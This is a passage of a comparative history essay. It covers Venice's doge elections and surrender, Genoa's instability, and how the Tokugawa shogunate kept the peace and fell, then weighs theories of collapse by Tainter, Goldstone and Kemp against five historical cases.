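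Francesco Foscari was elected doge in 1423 after his votes rose from 17 in one ballot to 26 in the next. His critics claimed that his supporters had pretended to back a man nobody wanted, so that others would turn to Foscari, and had then voted for Foscari themselves. Lines looked for a logic behind the sizes of the electoral committees and concluded that they were the designers' whims. Mowbray and Gollmann found that every stage before the last required the votes of three-quarters of the committee, rounded up.

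### How much did the procedure explain?

Coggins and Perali (1998) argue in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* that the voting rule for electing the doge contributed to the republic's long life. They point out that the 25 votes required at the end match a formula that, under certain conditions, always produces one clear winner, ruling out the situation in which voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But a clear winner is useful only if the losers accept him, and the formula cannot explain why they did.

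The dates also suggest that the 1268 election procedure deserves little of the credit. Before 1268, seven of 43 doges came from the previous doge's family, and six of those were sons. Afterwards this happened twice in 75 elections, and both times the new doge was a brother. But as Mowbray and Gollmann acknowledge, sons had already stopped succeeding their fathers in the eleventh century, when doges lost the right to appoint co-rulers. The worst plots came after the 1268 procedure was in use.

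The procedure also did not stop a broad group from keeping the dogeship to itself. The nobles were divided into old houses, which claimed to descend from Venice's founders, and new houses, which won all 29 elections from 1382 to 1612. If the old houses had held just 30% of the council, the chance of such a run in Mowbray and Gollmann's model would have been well under 1%. The new houses must have been coordinating, and bargaining among the electors must have mattered more than the model allows.

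The procedure may also have helped indirectly by favouring old men. Doges served for life, but those elected after 1268 held office for 6.85 years on average, compared with 11.35 for earlier ones. Merelo (2023), in *It's a Doge's Life*, describes this as a term limit in practice. A family that lost an election could expect another chance within a few years, which made waiting more attractive than plotting.

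### Why Genoa was less stable

Genoa, Venice's main commercial rival, also grew rich from trade with the eastern Mediterranean, but it went through repeated civil wars. In *Self-enforcing Political System and Economic Growth* (1997), the economic historian Avner Greif explains the difference by how each city dealt with its powerful clans. He describes Genoa's government as a voluntary alliance between clans that did not trust each other. From the late 1090s, the clans stayed armed to deter each other from seizing the city. They also held back from joint ventures abroad, because winning more trade would have made the city more tempting to seize.

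A threat from the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa pushed Genoa's clans to cooperate in the 1150s. When the threat faded, they fought a civil war that began in 1164. In 1194 they started hiring a podestà, an outsider who governed for one year with his own soldiers and then had to leave. His force was large enough to defeat either clan if the other joined him, so neither gained by attacking first.

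Genoa's podestà kept the peace without weakening the clans. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that this undermined the system in the long run, because each clan still had to stay strong in case the balance failed. Venice's rules made clans less useful, since a family could not win offices by force and could hold only one seat on a committee. Fighting later resumed in Genoa, which accepted French or Milanese rule several times between 1396 and 1528.

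A complicated election is not enough to keep the peace. In 1528 Genoa adopted its own complicated mixture of nominations, votes and lots, and grouped its nobles into 28 artificial clans. Molinari simulated the rules in *Much ado about nothing* and found them too biased to have brought the nobles together. Civil war broke out again in 1575.

Trade alone did not produce Venice's constitution, which limits what Puga and Trefler's theory can explain. Genoa had a similar trade boom but did not develop the same limits on power. Geography may also have helped Venice. Genoa's great families had castles and tenants in the nearby hills and could raise private armies there, while Venice's early nobles lived on islands with little farmland. With only two cities to compare, we can't separate the effect of Venice's rules from the effect of its geography.

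### Decline and surrender

The closed nobility could not replace families that died out. The number of adult male nobles fell from about 2,500 in the mid-sixteenth century to about 1,100 in 1797. Plague killed many in 1630, and rich families often let only one son marry to avoid dividing their property. Those who remained struggled to fill hundreds of posts, and poor nobles sold their votes.

Venice had to sell noble rank to pay for its wars. In 1646, while fighting the Ottomans over Crete, it began admitting families for 100,000 ducats each, and by 1718 more than a hundred had joined. This brought in money and new men, but only for a while. By 1775 Venetian noble rank had lost much of its appeal. The Great Council invited forty rich noble families from its mainland territories to apply that year, and only about ten did. Ludovico Manin, the last doge, came from a family that had bought its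 rank in 1651.

Venice's trade shrank in the same period. Portuguese ships began bringing spices around Africa after 1498, and Dutch and English merchants took over much of the Mediterranean trade in the seventeenth century. The Ottomans took Cyprus in 1571 and Crete in 1669. Puga and Trefler add that the galley monopoly had already pushed other nobles out of sea trade, and that industry had overtaken shipping by the mid-sixteenth century. The monopoly probably made the decline worse, but it cannot explain the new ocean routes.

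After its last Ottoman war ended in 1718, Venice stayed neutral and let its military weaken. This neutrality did little to protect it in 1796, when the French general Napoleon Bonaparte fought the Austrians on Venetian land. The mainland cities had their own councils but no voice in Venice's government, and in March 1797 leading men in Bergamo and Brescia broke away with French support. In April a Venetian fort fired on a French ship, which gave Bonaparte a reason to declare war.

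On 12 May 1797 the Great Council voted by 512 to 20 to give up power, although fewer than the 600 members its rules required for a valid vote were present. In October Bonaparte handed the city to Austria. A larger and more open nobility might have kept the mainland loyal, but it probably could not have defeated an army that had just beaten Austria. Genoa's republic, which had governed itself very differently, fell to the French a month after Venice's.

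## How did the Tokugawa shoguns keep the peace, and why did their rule end so quickly?

The Tokugawa made it dangerous for a lord to prepare a rebellion and hard for several lords to plan one together. They also had rules for choosing the next shogun. Japan had no large war between 1638 and the 1860s. But the shoguns had no national army and could not tax the lords' land, so they struggled to organise the country's defence after American warships arrived in 1853. Several large domains in the west began to act on their own, and in 1868 they overthrew the shogunate.

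### Hideyoshi's child heir

Toyotomi Hideyoshi, a general of humble birth, finished uniting Japan in 1590. Having no son at the time, he chose an adult nephew as his heir, but in 1593 one of his consorts had a boy, Hideyori. Two years later Hideyoshi forced the nephew to kill himself and had the nephew's wives and children executed. When Hideyoshi died in 1598, Hideyori was five. Five great lords had sworn to protect the boy, and the strongest of them was Tokugawa Ieyasu.

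Ieyasu soon began arranging marriages between his family and those of other lords, which Hideyoshi had banned. He defeated a coalition of rivals at Sekigahara in 1600, and the emperor, who by then had almost no power, named him shogun in 1603. Hideyori still held Osaka Castle and, according to *The Financial Dealings of the Lord Class* (Takatsuki, 2024), had too much influence to be just another local lord. Ieyasu attacked Osaka in 1614 and took it in 1615. Hideyori killed himself, and the victors beheaded his young son.

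### Choosing the next shogun

Ieyasu passed the title of shogun to his adult son Hidetada in 1605, after two years in office, but kept most of the power until he died in 1616. Hidetada did the same for his own son, Iemitsu, in 1623. The lords had therefore already accepted each new shogun before the old one died, so nobody had the kind of opportunity that Ieyasu had in 1598. Ieyasu also ruled that the eldest son should inherit, although Iemitsu's parents preferred his younger brother.

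Inheritance by the eldest son produced some weak shoguns, including small children and one man whose speech hardly anyone could understand. They did limited harm because a council of four or five senior officials could run the government. These officials came from families that had served the Tokugawa before Sekigahara, and most had only modest domains.

Three of Ieyasu's younger sons founded branch houses that could supply an heir if the main line died out. The main line ended in 1716 with the death of a six-year-old shogun, and Yoshimune, the head of one branch, succeeded him peacefully. Yoshimune and his son then created three more branches. Fifteen shoguns ruled in all, and no rival overthrew one before 1867.

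The most serious plot came in 1651, when Iemitsu died and left a ten-year-old heir. A group of masterless samurai planned to set fire to Edo (modern Tokyo), the shogun's capital, and seize its castle, but officials discovered the plan. Many samurai had lost their living because the shogunate confiscated the domains of lords who died without an heir. After the plot, the shogunate let most lords adopt an heir on their deathbeds, which removed one source of angry, unemployed warriors.

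### Controls on the lords

After Sekigahara, Ieyasu took land from more than eighty lords and gave much of it to his relatives and vassals. The Mori family, lords of Choshu in the far west, kept less than a third of their land. Trusted vassals received domains around Edo and along the main roads, while most former enemies ended up far from Edo.

The shogun ruled about 15% of the country directly, and some 260 lords governed most of the rest, according to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018). His land had a rated output of 4 million koku, and one koku was roughly the rice a person ate in a year. In the 1860s, 166 of the 266 domains were rated below 50,000 koku, so only a broad alliance of lords could have threatened him.

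Laws issued in 1615 made it harder for lords to ally against the shogun. They needed the shogun's permission to marry, could not build new castles, and had to report repairs to old ones. A separate order that year limited most lords to one castle. The shogunate enforced these rules even against powerful men. In 1619 Fukushima Masanori, who had fought for Ieyasu at Sekigahara, lost a domain of nearly 500,000 koku for repairing his flood-damaged castle without permission.

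The best-known control was alternate residence, which required lords to divide their time between their domains and Edo. It grew out of the practice of giving hostages. Many lords who had fought against Ieyasu offered him close relatives after their defeat (Clements 2022, *Alternate Attendance Parades in the Japanese Domain of Satsuma*), and the shogunate later extended this practice to all lords. According to *Exploring Japan's "Sankin Kōtai" System*, a law of 1635 fixed the rotation so that each year in the fourth month, one group of lords arrived in Edo and another went home. The lords' wives and heirs stayed in Edo permanently.

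The system brought many people to Edo. Vaporis's *Lordly Pageantry* (2005) estimates that from the early eighteenth century, 250,000 to 300,000 people lived in the lords' compounds there, or 20–30% of the city's population.

Alternate residence took a much larger share of some lords' budgets than of others'. Tosa, a domain on Shikoku, spent about 8% of its 1688 budget on the journey and another 36% on its Edo mansion, according to the online encyclopedia Samurai Archives. The larger domain of Kumamoto spent about 5% of its 1752 budget on the journey and 16% on its expenses in Edo, Kyoto and Osaka, according to Takatsuki. The two budgets may categorize costs differently, but even Kumamoto's total was about a fifth of its spending.

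Alternate attendance kept the lords poorer, but that probably wasn't its purpose, since the 1635 law required them to bring fewer followers on the grounds that large processions were wasteful. Clements traces the theory that the shoguns designed the system to keep lords too poor to rebel back at least to the scholar Ogyu Sorai, who died in 1728. Holding hostages and keeping lords regularly away from their domains were more direct safeguards. Recent research cited by Clements finds that from the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate could not enforce fixed dates, and lords came to Edo when it suited them. They still came, partly because the processions displayed their authority at home.

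### Warriors, farmers and foreigners

Hideyoshi had begun to separate warriors from farmers, and the Tokugawa kept the division. Most samurai moved to their lord's castle town and lived on a salary paid in rice. They no longer controlled villages where they could raise men, so they had little chance of rebelling without their lord. Each village largely ran its own affairs, and its members were jointly responsible for its taxes.

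The shogunate restricted foreign contact in the 1630s because it feared that Christian converts would be loyal to foreign powers and did not want western lords to grow rich from trade. In 1637 and 1638 a largely Christian revolt at Shimabara, near Nagasaki, took a very large army to defeat. The shogunate then expelled the Portuguese, and Nagasaki, which was open to Dutch and Chinese ships, became the only major port for foreign trade. The closure was incomplete, since Satsuma, in the far south-west, traded through the Ryukyu Islands (modern Okinawa), which it had conquered in 1609. Koyama and colleagues point out that the policy was easy to enforce because foreign threats were weak until the 1850s.

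### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in the 1540s, and by 1600 Japanese armies used them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and were almost free of them for over two centuries. Writers on gun control, and later on AGI, have repeated the story as a standard example of a country abandoning a powerful weapon.

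Japanese historians reject the idea that Japan gave up its guns, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*. Hideyoshi's order of 1588 to disarm farmers did list guns, but in practice its main purpose was to stop farmers from carrying swords, which marked a warrior's rank. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain in the south, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Even after the Shimabara revolt, a new lord returned the weapons his predecessor had confiscated from the surviving rebels.

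Guns lost their military use mainly because the wars ended. Severe punishments also discouraged people from using them against each other. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto describes an unwritten understanding between lords and villagers that protesters would fire guns as signals but not at people, and that lords would not shoot at protesters. Lords held back partly for fear that villagers would no longer accept their right to rule. The understanding could last because most protesters wanted lower taxes and did not want to overthrow anyone.

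Perrin was closer to the truth about production and technology. The shogunate supervised the main gunsmiths, and output in the city of Sakai fell from several thousand guns a year in the 1650s to about 500 at most by 1700. The Japanese had known about flintlocks since 1643 but kept using the older matchlock, which fired when a smouldering cord touched the powder. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, shows that guns became either tools or ceremonial objects, depending on who owned them. Neither use gave anyone much reason to improve them, so Japan's armies were badly out of date by 1853.

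### Rice taxes and a money economy

The lords collected most of their taxes in rice, which they sold to pay for everything else. According to Takatsuki, rice provided 96% of Kumamoto's revenue in 1752 and about 60% of the shogunate's in 1730. Meanwhile, farmers and merchants were earning more from cotton, silk, sake and other goods, which governments taxed much less. A fall in the price of rice therefore hurt the lords even when the country as a whole was doing well.

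The shogunate often raised money by reissuing its coins with less precious metal and keeping the difference. The first time, in 1695, it cut the gold content by about a third. In 1714 it restored the old standard. Prices then fell, with rice falling more than other goods, so in 1736 it debased the coins again. Between 1820 and 1844, new coins, interest on loans and other non-tax income made up 70–80% of its revenue.

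Samurai on fixed rice salaries fell into debt, and lords made their debts worse by withholding part of the samurai's pay. In 1789 the shogunate cancelled many of its own samurai's debts to rice brokers, who then became reluctant to lend to them. Lords also borrowed, mostly from Osaka merchants, and if a lord refused to repay, the merchant had almost no chance of getting the shogunate to enforce the debt.

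Famines in the 1780s and 1830s each killed hundreds of thousands of people. Lords often banned the sale of rice outside their domains, so food didn't reach the places that needed it most. In 1837 a former police official, Oshio Heihachiro, led a revolt in Osaka over the government's failure to feed the poor. The revolt lasted only a day, but the fires it started destroyed a large part of the city.

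The shogunate tried to reform in the early 1840s under its chief minister, Mizuno Tadakuni. He abolished merchant guilds, hoping to lower prices, but this disrupted trade. In 1843 he ordered lords with land near Edo and Osaka to exchange it for land elsewhere, so that the shogun would control the areas around both cities. Two centuries earlier, shoguns had moved lords around the country almost at will, but this time the lords objected, the shogunate withdrew the order, and Mizuno lost his post.

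Some domains did better. Satsuma told its creditors in the 1830s that it would repay its huge debt over 250 years without interest, and it made large profits by forcing islanders to grow sugar. Choshu also rescheduled its debts and built up a separate reserve fund. Both domains were large, compact and far from Edo, while the shogun's lands were scattered. Historians remember these two because they won, and many other domains stayed poor.

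Financial trouble alone did not bring down the shogunate. It had been short of money for well over a century, but no lord had rebelled, and nobody had yet tested how weak it had become.

### From Perry to the Restoration

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy brought four warships into the bay near Edo and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate's leading councillor asked the lords for advice, which was very unusual. They could not agree, but lords who had never had a say in foreign policy now expected one. Perry returned the next year with more ships, and the shogunate agreed to open two ports.

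A second American treaty, in 1858, allowed trade, limited Japan's control over its own tariffs and let American consuls try Americans accused of crimes in Japan. The emperor refused to approve it, but the shogunate's chief minister, Ii Naosuke, had it signed anyway. The shogun was also dying without a son. The branch houses had prevented a succession crisis in 1716, but this time two of them offered rival candidates. Ii chose Iemochi, a twelve-year-old, over Yoshinobu, an adult whom several powerful lords supported. Ii punished about a hundred opponents, and in March 1860 samurai killed him outside Edo Castle.

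The shogunate then tried to strengthen itself by allying with the emperor, and in 1862 Iemochi married the emperor's sister. The same year the effective ruler of Satsuma marched to Kyoto, the emperor's capital, with about a thousand soldiers and then escorted an imperial envoy to Edo to demand reforms. The shogunate gave way, requiring lords to spend only 100 days in Edo every three years and allowing their families to go home. This was meant to save money for coastal defence, but the families had served as hostages, and the shogunate no longer held them. It tried to restore the old rules in 1864, but many lords ignored it.

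Satsuma and Choshu, two domains in western Japan, learned how strong the foreigners were by fighting them. Satsuma samurai killed an English merchant in 1862, and British ships bombarded the domain's capital the following year. Choshu fired on foreign ships in 1863 after the emperor called for foreigners to be expelled, and in 1864 British, French, Dutch and American ships destroyed its coastal guns. Both domains then put more effort into buying Western weapons.

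Choshu also fought the shogunate. Its troops attacked the imperial palace gates in Kyoto in 1864 and lost. The shogunate then sent an army drawn from many domains against Choshu, whose leaders submitted without a battle. But within months, radicals used new units that mixed samurai with commoners to take control of the domain. In March 1866 Choshu made a secret alliance with Satsuma, which had helped it buy thousands of modern rifles.

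The shogunate attacked Choshu again that summer. Satsuma refused to take part, and other lords sent troops reluctantly, many with old weapons. Choshu's smaller army won on several fronts. Iemochi died in August at twenty, and the shogunate used his death as a reason to stop fighting. Rice prices had soared during the war, and riots had broken out in Edo and Osaka.

After this defeat, the lords no longer had to assume that the shogunate would win. The new shogun, Yoshinobu, was the adult candidate whom Ii had rejected in 1858. He began to modernise the army with French help and planned a stronger central government. Koyama and colleagues cite the historian William Beasley's view that these plans hastened the civil war, because Satsuma and Choshu feared losing their chance to defeat the shogunate.

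In November 1867 Yoshinobu handed his authority back to the emperor, a boy of fifteen. The proposal came from Tosa, whose former lord was loyal to the Tokugawa. Yoshinobu probably expected to lead a new council of lords, since he still had far more land than any of them. But on 3 January 1868, in what is now called the Meiji Restoration, Satsuma and its allies seized the palace with their troops, announced that the emperor would rule directly, and demanded that Yoshinobu give up his land.

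Later that month, near Kyoto, about 5,000 of the emperor's supporters defeated some 15,000 of Yoshinobu's. The emperor's side was better organised, and his banner persuaded some lords to change sides. Yoshinobu fled to Edo and surrendered its castle that spring. Fighting continued in the north until 1869. *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (Howell, 2024) argues that the warfare was not merely a consequence of the political upheaval. The war of 1866 supports this, because Choshu's victory did much to make the upheaval possible.

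The controls that kept any one lord from starting a war also help explain why the shogunate fell so fast. They gave the lords no practice in working together and no stake in the shogun's government. Once the shogunate looked weak, most lords waited to see who would win. They could also abandon the shogun without rejecting lawful government, because every shogun had ruled in the emperor's name.

### Why Japan reorganised faster than China

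The new government quickly abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and ended the samurai's salaries in 1876. China's government faced the same foreign powers but lost control to its provinces. Ko and colleagues had argued that threats from several directions tend to divide a country, and Koyama and colleagues add that the effect depends on the country's size.

Their model treats a country as a line with a threat at each end. A government is strongest at its base and weaker farther away, and its cost rises with the square of its strength. Suppose stopping an invader takes a strength of 10 at each border. Two governments, one near each border, would together pay 10² + 10² = 200. A single government in the middle needs extra strength to make up for the distance. In a small country, where it loses 2 on the way to the border, it needs 12 and pays 12² = 144, so one government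 is cheaper. In a large country, where it loses 6, it needs 16 and pays 16² = 256, so two are cheaper.

The history partly fits this. In 1874 Chinese officials argued over whether to defend the coast or the inland frontier with Russia, while provincial governors built their own shipyards. In Japan, both the shogunate and its enemies wanted a stronger central government but disagreed about who should run it. Ordinary people resisted reform in both countries. Protesters forced the closure of China's first working railway, which officials tore up in 1877. Japan's government crushed farmers' revolts against the new land tax, schools and conscription, but cut the tax from 3% of land value to 2.5% in 1877. That year it also defeated a samurai rebellion in Satsuma, a domain that had helped bring it to power.

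The theory is less convincing as a general rule. Korea and Vietnam were smaller than Japan but lost their independence because, Koyama and colleagues argue, the smallest states were too weak to resist. Reform should therefore succeed in medium-sized states, but the model does not define that range in advance. Russia broke up after 1917, as the theory predicts for large states, but like China it regained a strong central government within a few decades.

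Japan also had advantages that the model leaves out. Its reformers could claim to be restoring an ancient monarchy, while many Chinese reformers came to see the Manchu court as an obstacle. Japan's crisis also came at a fortunate time, since the American Civil War occupied the United States from 1861 to 1865. A review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* praises the book for showing that the Tokugawa period laid many of the foundations for what followed. The lords' governments had spent two centuries surveying land, keeping records and collecting taxes, and the new government took over much of that work along with many of the samurai who had done it.

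## Do the five cases share causes of survival and failure?

The five political orders had more in common when they ended than while they lasted. They chose rulers and raised money in different ways, and they faced different enemies. But at the end, each government was too weak to defeat its challengers, and the challengers could rule without its institutions. Each of the main theories of collapse explains some of these endings much better than others, and five cases are too few to show which theory is right.

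### The five cases compared

| Case | Succession | Hold over the elite | Revenue | Outside threat | Shared belief | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Usually father to son | Offices, land and gifts to temples | Grain and labour, partly from royal estates | Weak at first; later Hyksos, Kush, Persia, Greeks, Rome | The king upholds the right order of the world | Rome annexes the country, 30 BCE |
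| China | The emperor chooses among his sons | Appointed officials, later selected by examination | Land tax based on registers | Steppe nomads; foreign navies from the 1840s | Heaven gives one ruler the right to the whole country | The army mutinies, provinces break away, the court abdicates, 1912 |
| Rome | No settled rule | Citizenship, protection of property, army pay | Taxes from the provinces | Germanic peoples, Persia, Arabs, Turks | Roman law and citizenship, later Christianity | West: troops in Italy depose the emperor, 476. East: the Ottomans take Constantinople, 1453 |
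| Venice | Lots and votes; the doge serves for life | Short terms, jobs for nobles, the Council of Ten | Trade and mainland taxes, later sales of noble rank | Ottomans and mainland powers | The republic belongs to no single family | The Great Council gives up power to France, 1797 |
| Tokugawa Japan | Eldest son, with branch houses in reserve | Hostages, alternate residence, confiscation of land | Rice from the shogun's own land, and coinage | Very weak until 1853 | The shogun rules in the emperor's name | Western domains overthrow the shogunate, 1868 |

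All five governments gave the elite reasons to cooperate. Roman landowners got protection for their property, Chinese families could hope for careers in government, and Venetian nobles got jobs and votes. The Tokugawa relied more on threats, and most lords did not defend the regime once it looked weak.

In Egypt and China, beliefs about the right to rule protected the monarchy better than the individual ruler, because a rebel could claim to be restoring the proper order. In Japan, a similar belief protected the emperor but not the shogun.

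The cases differ most in how they chose rulers. Only the Tokugawa had a firm rule that the eldest son inherited, and their order was the shortest-lived of the five. The Roman Empire survived in the East for almost a thousand years after 476 without settling how to choose its rulers.

### Succession in Europe

A much larger sample suggests that the rule of succession mattered a great deal to the rulers themselves. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) covers 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states used primogeniture, in which the eldest son succeeds. In others, the elite elected the king or the throne went to the king's brother.

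| Rule | Monarchs | Deposed by rivals at home | Average reign (years) | Average age gap between monarch and successor (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 15.3 |
| Brother succession | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 9.6 |

Kokkonen and Sundell attribute the differences to two dangers rulers face. If a ruler has no clear heir, his supporters cannot expect anyone to reward their loyalty after his death, so they start looking for the next leader. If he does have an heir, the heir may want the throne early. Primogeniture reduces both dangers, because everyone knows who comes next and a son is usually young enough to wait. A brother, by contrast, is nearly as old as the king and may die before him.

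Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same state, because strong kings might have been better able to impose primogeniture. The risk of deposition was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. But they counted a succession law only if at least one heir had taken the throne under it and held it for a year. This excluded laws that failed immediately, which probably makes primogeniture look better, since it was the rule that states were newly adopting.

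Later research studied civil wars in 28 European states over 800 years. To isolate the effect of a change of ruler, it used the natural deaths of monarchs, which are unlikely to result from a coming war. Opalo's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) reports that successions greatly increased the risk of civil war, and that the risk fell when hereditary monarchy replaced election. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports that other succession rules had the advantage of producing adult kings who were readier to fight.

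The evidence that primogeniture also protected states is weaker. Of the 19 states in Kokkonen and Sundell's data that used it throughout, ten survived to the end of the period and only one fell to conquest. Most of the other eight joined other states through royal families. All eleven states that never used it lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. But at least five of those nine, including the Byzantine Empire, were in the path of the Ottomans, so their location may explain much of the difference.

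Keeping rulers safe is also different from keeping a political order alive. China, Rome and Venice each lasted about a thousand years or more without primogeniture. China and Rome survived the violent loss of many emperors, and Venice gave its doge so little power that few people had reason to overthrow him.

### Foreign powers and weak governments

Foreign powers contributed to all five endings, but in very different ways. Rome annexed Egypt, the Ottomans stormed Constantinople, and France forced Venice to surrender. In the western Roman Empire, Germanic groups had taken provinces whose taxes paid the army, but troops serving in Italy deposed the emperor. Foreign wars and treaties discredited the governments of China and Japan before Chinese soldiers and Japanese lords overthrew them.

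The political orders of Egypt and China had also survived earlier foreign conquests. Persians and Greeks ruled as pharaohs, and Mongols and Manchus ruled as emperors of China. These conquerors kept the institutions they needed. The Manchus had set up ministries on the Chinese model before they took Beijing. The Romans in Egypt and the Ottomans in Constantinople had their own ways of governing and could do without the old ones. In China in 1912, a general could become president instead of emperor.

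This pattern fits all five endings, but it is partly circular, because an order that a conqueror keeps has not ended. The pattern is useful only if we can tell beforehand whether a conqueror will need the old institutions, and the Manchu ministries suggest that we sometimes can.

The claim that each government had already lost state capacity fits some cases better than others. The western Roman government had lost its richest provinces, and the last Byzantine emperor ruled little more than a city. The Ptolemies had depended on Rome's goodwill for more than a century. Venice could still govern itself but could not fight a major power. The Tokugawa had never been able to tax the whole country, so they had little national capacity to lose. The Qing collected far more tax in their last decade than in the 1890s but no longer controlled enough of the army.

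Weak governments could also last a long time. Venice stayed neutral and poorly armed for almost eighty years, and the shogunate was short of money for well over a century. After the Greeks recovered Constantinople in 1261, their much poorer empire survived for 192 years. Weakness made the endings possible, but it does not explain when they happened.

### The rising cost of solving problems

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, rules and specialists, all of which take resources to maintain. They usually choose the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so each further step costs more and achieves less. Eventually the government spends most of its income on keeping what it has and has little in reserve. It can then no longer afford to deal with a bad harvest or invasion that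 it could once have handled. Some regions find that they are better off without the government, and the society breaks up into simpler parts.

Tainter's theory fits the western Roman Empire best, since its taxes and army grew while its territory did not. It also partly fits the eastern empire, which survived by cutting its costs. It fits the Qing badly, because their tax revenue per head fell as the population grew, and having too few officials for that population is hard to describe as too much complexity. The shogunate also had a fairly simple central government. Tainter's supporters could reply that both governments avoided reforms because the returns would have been too low, but then the theory would fit growing and stagnant governments equally well.

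*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* turns the idea into an equation:

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt))

Here x is an empire's territory, r is its initial growth rate, and α is the rate at which the burden of running it grows. Time t is zero at the empire's peak. Long before the peak, the exponential term is close to zero and the empire grows at rate r. At the peak the term equals 1 and growth stops. Afterwards the term exceeds 1 and the empire shrinks faster and faster.

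The model assumes decline rather than explaining it, because the burden in this equation depends only on time. An empire that gave up half its land would carry the same burden the next year as one that gave up nothing, which is the opposite of what happened in seventh-century Byzantium.

The researchers looked for the burden in historical records. For Britain, the fitted α is about 7% a year, so the burden doubles every ten years. Britain's Colonial Service grew at a similar rate, from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. But the model estimates that the empire peaked in 1923, and much of this growth came later, so it may have been a response to the empire's problems. The Qing evidence has a similar weakness, because most of the growth in spending came from fighting rebellions.

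China is the only one of the five cases among the fourteen empires in the sample. Its series follows the Qing and then the Republic of China, but the last two points, for 1949 and 1979, cover only the area the Republic governed from Taiwan. Most of the apparent loss of territory therefore comes from the Nationalists' defeat in a civil war, after which the Communists governed almost all of the same land.

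The researchers also require an empire to keep the same basic institutions throughout, and the Chinese revolution broke that continuity. They leave out Rome because its administration grew with its territory and it stayed near its peak for a long time, and Byzantium because it reorganised itself repeatedly. These are reasonable limits on the model, but they remove two of the best examples of how an empire can last.

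### Population, rivals and debt

The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed a different theory in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). In a farming society, a growing population raises food prices and lowers wages. The government's costs rise with prices, but its tax revenue often does not, so it borrows. Meanwhile, wealthy families have more sons, and trade creates newly rich families, but the number of high offices hardly changes. A revolt becomes likely when the government is bankrupt, the elite is divided and the population is poor at the same time.

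Goldstone measures this pressure by multiplying the three parts together. If each has a normal value of 1, doubling one raises the product to 2, but doubling all three raises it to 8. A government with serious debt can therefore survive if its elite is united and its people are fairly well fed.

The historical scientist Peter Turchin extended the theory to cycles of growth and crisis, which usually last one to three centuries. He emphasizes "elite overproduction", in which many more people expect high positions than a society can provide. A crisis ends when war, ruin or loss of rank has reduced the number of these people.

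The Qing in 1850 are a good example. The population had more than doubled in two centuries, tax revenue had not kept up, and far more men took the examinations than could win a degree. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping revolt, had failed them several times. The theory may also help explain why Chinese dynasties repeatedly fell, but not why a new dynasty rebuilt the empire each time.

But the Qing outlasted the Taiping revolt by almost fifty years, and the final endings in the other cases fit Goldstone's account less well. Japan's shogunate had debts and many poor samurai, which are two parts of that account, but their usual cause, population growth, was almost absent between the 1720s and the 1840s. The number of Venetian noblemen fell by more than half in the republic's last 250 years, which is the opposite of elite overproduction. There is little sign that population growth caused the western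 Roman Empire's crisis in the fifth century.

The theory seems better at explaining civil wars within an order than the end of the order itself. This may be because Goldstone and Turchin concentrate on internal pressures, while Rome, the Ottomans and France could conquer a neighbour at any stage of its cycle.

### Inequality and extraction

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who compiled the MOROS data, puts most of the blame on inequality. He calls large societies in which some people dominate others by force "Goliaths". On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he argued that they formed where people grew food that others could easily see, steal and store, where a small group could control the best weapons, and where it was hard to leave. Grain meets the first condition, but yams and bananas spoil too quickly. Kemp thinks this is why New Guinea, where farming began about as early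 as in Egypt, never developed a state.

Once such a society exists, power becomes more concentrated. Property tends to gain value faster than wages, and rich families can use their wealth to buy political influence, spread their ideas or hire soldiers. They take a growing share of what others produce. In *'Self-termination is most likely'*, a newspaper interview, Kemp says that this leads to corruption, fighting within the elite, a poorer, less healthy population, and bad decisions by a small group. Disease, war or a change in climate then breaks the weakened society.

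Egypt fits the first part of this theory very well, because the Nile valley had storable grain and its farmers had nowhere better to go. The later Roman West fits the second part, since one estimate in Resilience puts its wealth inequality at three-quarters of the highest possible level. But the East had the same tax system and its own great landowners, so we would need a similar estimate for it to tell whether inequality explains their different outcomes.

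Venice is a harder case because a few families dominated the galley trade by the early sixteenth century, but the republic lasted for nearly three hundred more years. In China, the Qing government took only about 1% of economic output in tax. Landlords and local officials took more than that, but nobody knows how much more, so we can't say whether total extraction was rising.

Kemp's publisher, Penguin, says that inequality, extraction, corruption and over-expansion brought down these societies "in every case". The table does not support this. Tokugawa Japan did not overexpand, and Venice had lost most of its overseas empire long before 1797. *Goliath's Curse* (Ikenberry 2026), a review of the book, adds environmental damage and poor leadership to the list. With so many possible causes, almost any society will show several of them at any time. To test the theory, researchers would have to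 measure these causes in societies that did not collapse as well.

Kemp also thinks large states are more fragile. The Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse* gives an average lifespan of 155 years for the largest states, compared with 326 for all states. This pattern may hold for single dynasties and governments, but China and Rome were by far the largest of the five orders, and only Egypt outlasted them.

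In *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*, Lawson and Oak (2018) built a model in which growing inequality causes sudden collapse. In the model, all factions produce equal resources. Those that cooperate pool their resources and share them according to power, which makes the strong factions stronger each round. A faction that rebels keeps what it produces, minus a penalty, and gains some power.

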